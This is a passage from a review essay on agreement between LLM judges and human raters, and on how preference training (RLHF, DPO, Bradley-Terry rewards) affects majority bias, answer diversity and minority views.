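Goel and colleagues conclude that agreement is higher on the more objective criterion. The percentages support this, but the kappas mostly don't. GPT-5's kappa is the same on both criteria, and Claude's is higher on the supposedly subjective one.

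The percentages differ largely because experts usually preferred the trained model's plan on requirements (77.1% of comparisons) but not on clarity (43.7%). A judge that always chose that plan, without reading either, would match the experts' individual verdicts at about those rates. The kappas are imprecise with only 100 goals, so there may be a real difference between the criteria, but this study isn't good evidence for one.

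The experts and judges also checked each plan against a list of requirements. The judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most experts said that a plan failed an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts said that it passed. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the judges were stricter. So people and models can disagree often on a question that sounds checkable, simply because one is stricter than the other.

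### The same answers, raters and models

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that human disagreement doesn't fully explain the gap. The study used 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people scored each answer on whether it did what the question asked (task quality), whether its language was acceptable, and whether it contained made-up claims (hallucinations). Five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, then scored the same answers. The researchers class task quality as objective and the other two qualities as subjective.

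| Quality | Correlation between two people | Between a model and a person | Between two models | Model–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

People agreed less on the two subjective qualities, language and hallucinations, which lowers the maximum correlation a model could reach. By the square-root rule that Cumlin used for speech recordings, a perfect predictor of average opinion would correlate with one person at about 0.69 on task quality and 0.60 on the subjective qualities. The models reached 61% of that maximum on task quality. Had they done the same on the subjective qualities, they would have correlated with people at about 0.36 on language and 0.37 on hallucinations, but the actual correlations were 0.21 and 0.24.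 Extra disagreement among people therefore explains only about 25% to 30% of the drop in correlation from task quality.

The pattern also held within each topic: health, money and everyday life. Agreement between models and people was 85% to 92% of the human level for task quality and 49% to 66% for the other two.

On task quality, the average of two models matched people slightly better than another person did. On the subjective qualities, the average of all five models matched people less well than another person did, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never close the gap. Averaging cancels errors that differ from model to model, but these models' judgments departed from people's in the same ways.

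Subjectivity less clearly explains the remaining gap. Whether an answer contains made-up claims is largely a question of fact, even if raters can't always check it. Judging whether language is acceptable is close to judging grammar, on which models often match English speakers well. The models may know some of these languages poorly. In Bengali, they correlated with each other much more than with people (a difference of 0.227), but in Telugu the difference was only 0.005. Task quality was also the only objective quality, so something particular to it could explain why models did better on it.

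The researchers' second dataset, of medical advice in three Indian languages, shows why separate human ratings matter. When choosing the better of two answers, models had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. Agreement with people was low, but nobody can tell how well two people would have agreed with each other, because the dataset combines its annotators' labels without recording who gave which.

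### Seeing the same qualities but choosing differently

A chatbot user wrote that someone had stolen all their lamps and asked how they must have felt. One reply said "de-lighted", and the other expressed sympathy and suggested reporting the theft to the police. All seven people who compared the replies picked the first as funnier and the second as more empathetic, as did every model that gave a consistent answer. But the people preferred the sympathetic reply overall by four votes to two, with one abstention, while the models chose the pun by 13 to 8.

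The example comes from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, who separate what a judge notices about two replies from how much each quality counts towards the final choice. They model the choice like this:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Each d is +1 if reply A has more of a quality, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if the judge gives no clear answer. Each w is the weight the judge puts on that quality, and b is a general leaning towards A or B. In the lamp example, the pun scores +1 for humour and −1 for empathy. With b at zero, a judge who gives humour a weight of 1.5 and empathy 0.5 has a 73% chance of choosing the pun. Swapping the weights lowers the chance to 27%, even though the judge sees the same qualities in the replies.

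Across 23 such cases, the majority of people and the majority of models agreed on which reply had more of a given quality in 54 of 55 comparisons, and in the remaining one the people were tied. The two majorities agreed on which reply was better in only 13 of the 22 cases where the people had a majority.

This contrast is larger than it would be for typical replies, because the researchers chose 21 of the 23 cases from those that had divided the models. In several, the models split 10 to 11, so one changed vote would have reversed their majority. A majority that narrow would match people's about half the time, whatever people thought. The researchers also picked two or three qualities per case, and many, such as humour and conciseness, were easy to see. The cases show that people and models can notice the same things and still choose differently, but they don't show how often this happens.

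The rest of the study is much larger and compares models with one another. Cao and colleagues had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. Two models chose the same winner 74.0% of the time and agreed about qualities 88.2% of the time. The second figure includes only comparisons in which both models gave a clear answer that didn't change when the replies were swapped. When the researchers counted unclear answers as a third option, models agreed slightly less about qualities than about winners.

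Models also rated some important qualities differently. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which reply was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Weighting the qualities differently therefore explains only part of the disagreement over winners. It does seem to matter, since two models that agreed on at least 20 qualities and conflicted on none still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

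If the weights models give to different qualities cause some of the mismatch, changing those weights should reduce it. The researchers kept each model's judgements about the qualities and used some of the labels in each of 17 datasets to learn new weights for that dataset. On new pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. Only nine of the datasets contain human preferences, and the others use AI preferences or benchmark answers, so the gain doesn't measure agreement with people alone.

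Jia and colleagues give a starker example of how much weights can matter. They used a reward model to rank 12 chatbots on DailyBench, a set of 522 everyday requests from LMArena. When they told it to favour detailed analysis, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last. When they told it to favour short, readable replies, the two swapped places.

### Why the two explanations overlap

People also differ in how much weight they give each quality. On the cases that had divided the models, two people agreed about qualities 92.8% of the time but about the better reply only 57.6% of the time. This may be why low human agreement and low model agreement so often occur together. When one program works and the other crashes, nearly everyone gives that fact the most weight, so people agree with each other and models agree with them. When the choice is between a funny reply and a kind one,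 no single quality decides it, so both people and models can differ. The subject affects how much people disagree, so the two explanations partly overlap.

Human disagreement explains much of why scores fall on contested questions, but it can't be the only cause of the gap between domains. If it were, models would match the majority on nearly all questions where people mostly agree, whatever the domain. Instead, the large models in STAR went against clear majorities far more often than noise in the panels can explain, and the models in the Oogiri study overrated misplaced jokes that people found unfunny.

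To measure how much the subject matters, a study would have to give the same models questions from every domain, have equally large panels answer them, and compare only questions with similar levels of consensus. If 90% of people agreed on each question, and a model matched the majority on 97% of grammar questions but only 80% of humour questions, greater human disagreement about humour couldn't explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to such a study because they used the same raters and models throughout, but they compared three qualities of one kind of answer rather than whole domains.

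## How does training on human preferences affect agreement?

Developers train models on people's choices so that people will like the replies, which should bring the models closer to the majority. But the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority prefers. With three or more options, it can also favour one that most people wouldn't choose.

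### From votes to a tuned model

Suppose many people compare replies A and B, and 60% prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these votes exactly must score A ahead of B by:

r_A − r_B = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward without moving too far from where it started:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

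KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β is the penalty weight, which sets how much that movement costs. The best solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two replies, this gives:

tuned odds of A over B = starting odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the starting odds are equal and β is 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, as people would. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that needs no separate reward model, but it fits the same formula and has the same best solution.

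The table shows how often the tuned model gives A when it has only these two replies to choose from.

| People who prefer A | Starts at 50%, β = 1 | Starts at 50%, β = 0.1 | Starts at 10%, β = 1 | Starts at 10%, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 14% | 87% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.9% | 25% | over 99.9% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that the tuned model reproduces people's split only when β is 1 and the starting model gives every reply the same probability. With no penalty, the tuned model would always give the more popular reply, even if people preferred it by only 51 to 49. But a model that strongly favours the minority's reply before training may still favour it afterwards, as in the third row, where β is 1.

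Xiao and colleagues tested two small models and found that the starting probabilities of two randomly generated replies were usually very unequal, perhaps because longer replies are less probable. But these are probabilities of exact wordings. A model can word the same advice in many ways, so the starting probabilities of two pieces of advice may be closer to equal.

The derivation assumes plenty of votes, a reward model that fits them exactly and training that finds the best solution. Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models can exaggerate a narrow majority before the language model is tuned. If A's lead is 3 points instead of 0.41, the tuned model gives A 95% of the time even with equal starting odds and a β of 1. This may help explain why models repeated the same advice on questions that divided STAR's raters evenly.

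### When the reward doesn't follow the majority

A reward model that fits the votes scores the majority's choice highest when there are two replies, but may not when there are three. Suppose 51 people rank the replies A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many of the 100 people prefer each row's reply to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
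| A | – | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| B | 49 | – | 100 | 74.5 |
| C | 49 | 0 | – | 24.5 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other two replies, but B has the highest average. This average is called the Borda score, after a voting rule that ranks options by how well they do against all the others.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on everyone's pooled votes ranks replies by their Borda scores. Fitted to this example, the reward model scores B 0.71 points higher than A, which implies that 67% of people prefer B, although only 49% do. If a language model starts out equally likely to give A or B, tuning it on this reward with a β of 0.1 would make it give B more than 99.9% of the time.

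The proof assumes unlimited votes, a reward model that can give any reply any score, and people comparing every pair equally often. If people compared only A and B, the reward model would rank A first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this dependence on which pairs people compare a key limitation of RLHF.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the reward does follow the majority when a single person judges each pair. Developers often collect data this way, but the "majority" for each pair is then just one person's opinion. If a different randomly chosen person judged each pair in the example, A would win both of its comparisons only about 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51).

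B could still be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda scoring can favour a widely acceptable second choice over one that a majority strongly prefers. Whether that is better depends on how much people care, which their rankings don't show.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where following the majority does harm. A chatbot for college applicants has mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on these users' comparisons of replies makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose that mentioning them makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. The average user is then 1.2 points better off when the chatbot mentions the grants, even though four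 in five would prefer that it didn't. The researchers proved that no method can always determine from such comparisons which reply has the higher average benefit.

### How much benefit can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit users could lose in the worst case. They define distortion as the highest average benefit a model could have provided, divided by the average benefit it does provide after training. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

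(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

Here, s measures how reliably people choose the reply that benefits them more. At s = 5, someone choosing between the best and worst possible replies picks the best 99.3% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5, so even the best method would give some populations only about 40% of the benefit they could have had.

A method called Nash learning reaches this limit. It looks for a reply, or a random mix of replies, that no alternative would beat in a vote. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's when s is large. With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit users of current chatbots lose.

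Without a penalty, Nash learning would always choose A in the three-reply example, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two replies. This would give 49 people their least favourite reply. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with the photograph, painting and cartoon described earlier, Nash learning would choose each option a third of the time.

### Base and tuned models as predictors

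To see what tuning does in practice, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on SimBench. They grouped the questions by how divided people were, using normalised entropy:

entropy = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …) / log(number of options)

Each p is the share of people who chose an option. The entropy is 0 if everyone chose the same option and 1 if people split evenly between all the options.

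Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as people became more divided, and it disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. With two options, that is a split of about 76 to 24, so tuning may stop helping even where there is a clear majority. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models. The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but it comes from averages over groups of questions, so single questions could vary much more.

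Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers questioned the models. They read the base models' internal probabilities for each option but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because that worked much better for tuned models. The comparison therefore changes the method as well as the training. A base model that could barely handle the multiple-choice format might spread its probability evenly over the options. It would then do badly where people agree and well where they are split, even if tuning had removed no knowledge of people's opinions.

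Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning directly added 6.46 points to the average score, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but subtracted 1.74 points by making the predictions less varied. The net effect depended on the model's size. Tuning generally helped models with more than 10 billion parameters, but the OLMo-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters beat their tuned versions.

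Training on the choices people made, instead of which replies they preferred, may preserve more of their disagreement. Centaur, a Llama model trained on records of psychology experiments, kept more of its base model's ability to predict divided opinions. But it scored 8.5 on SimBench overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version of the same base model.

### Do tuned models repeat themselves more?

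*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B answered each of 200 questions about common misconceptions ten times, and Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for the tuned model, compared with 1.0% for the base model. The tuned model's answers formed an average of 3.6 groups per question, compared with 9.3 for the base model.

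Other models changed much less. The share of questions with only one group was 5.5% for a tuned Llama model and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral model. Longer answers also reduced repetition. In a test of 50 questions, the tuned Qwen model's share fell from 32% with answers averaging 27 words to 8% with answers averaging 115. Some of that drop comes from the measure itself, since longer texts are less likely to share enough letter pairs.

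To find out which stage of training was responsible, Liu examined two sets of models whose developers had released versions from each stage.

| Average number of groups among ten answers | Base model | After training on example replies | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, based on Mistral | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3, based on Llama | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu blames preference training for making answers more uniform because, in the Zephyr models, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But that is a rise from only 3 questions to 8, and the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages. In the Tulu models, variety increased slightly in the final stage, which also included rewards for answers that a program could check. So preference training doesn't always make answers much more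 uniform, and other stages can also reduce variety.

Repetition is also often harmless on this test. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model answered all ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. Repeating a correct answer doesn't leave out a minority view. Repetition would be more worrying on questions of taste or values, which the test mostly doesn't cover.

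### Do tuned models lose other views or stop expressing them?

A model might give fewer different answers because it puts several views into each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 questions about controversial topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. The chat model's answers were more alike, but they more often presented both sides and were longer, averaging 412 words against the base model's 37. On a separate set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated most of what the chat model left out as unhelpful.

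Lake and colleagues also showed that a base model could imitate a tuned one if the prompt included example replies and hints about what to say. The imitations were as similar to the tuned models' replies as those replies were to each other. This suggests that tuning mostly brings out behaviour the base model already had, though it doesn't show that a tuned model keeps all of the base model's knowledge.

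Some evidence suggests that tuned models keep much of the base model's diversity. Liu cites a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, which recovered 66.8% of that diversity without retraining. Claude 3 Opus also stated relatively accurate percentages in the survey test by Meister and colleagues. Tuned models therefore seem to retain information about many views that they rarely express unless someone asks. The remaining third of the diversity may be lost, or a better prompt might recover it.

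### Making rewards reflect the size of a majority

Developers could start by teaching the reward model the difference between a narrow majority and a large one. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, did this with a margin term m:

m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

Here n is the number of votes. If 8 out of 10 votes go to A, m is 0.6, and if the votes are tied, m is 0. Training lowers the loss, so a larger m pushes the reward model to score the chosen reply further above the other one. Since most datasets have only one human vote per pair, Llama 3 70B supplied ten artificial votes for each.

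They then tested the reward model on 150 pairs, comparing its predictions with three people's average estimate of how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The gain is small for so few pairs, and the estimates were guesses about other people's preferences, not votes.

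Estimating the split more accurately doesn't by itself protect minority views. Even if the reward model correctly estimates that 60% of people prefer A, a language model tuned with a β of 0.1 still produces A 98% of the time.

Other methods aim more directly at following the majority. If one reply beats every other in a vote, Nash learning picks it, as long as the penalty allows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a way to train simple reward models whose rankings contradict majority votes less often than those of the standard Bradley-Terry version. Neither is designed to give the losing side a share of the answers.

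### Keeping minority views

Xiao and colleagues changed the tuning step so that a 60 to 40 preference in the reward model should lead to a 60 to 40 mix of answers from the tuned model. They did this by replacing the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for variety. The basic version made a small model produce gibberish, so they applied the bonus only to replies that the starting model was already reasonably likely to give. This reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Any errors in the reward model would remain, and the researchers didn't compare the answers with people's own split.

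A mix like this preserves minority views but lowers agreement with the majority. If 60% of people prefer A and the model gives A 60% of the time, it matches the majority in only 60% of its answers. Sampling value profiles, the method Russo and colleagues used on moral dilemmas, has the same effect. Liu describes two other training methods meant to keep answers varied. H-DPO adds a bonus for variety, while DivPO favours replies that are both good and unusual. Liu hadn't yet tested whether either reduces repetition.

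Asking a tuned model how opinions are divided avoids this trade-off, because the model can report both the majority's and the minority's choices in one reply. It also needs no retraining. But it helps only users who want to know what others think, and the stated percentages may be wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The training data mixed votes for the more helpful reply with votes for the less harmful one, without labels to tell them apart. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each reply by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary requests fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method could protect a minority from replies it would hate, but it could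 also rule out a reply that a minority badly needs if the majority dislikes it enough.

A model that knows something about its users can tailor its answers to them. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that gives different answers to different groups of users, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the benefit of its best single option instead of 78%. Coffee ratings are much simpler than replies to open-ended questions, and the method requires knowing which groups a user belongs to.

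Jia and colleagues' small reward model takes a description of the user's criteria as input. It picked the matching reply 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4.1. The test was fairly easy, because GPT-4o had written the criteria after seeing both replies, writing one set to favour each reply. The result shows that the reward model can follow a stated preference, including an unpopular one, but not that it can infer what a user wants from an ordinary request.
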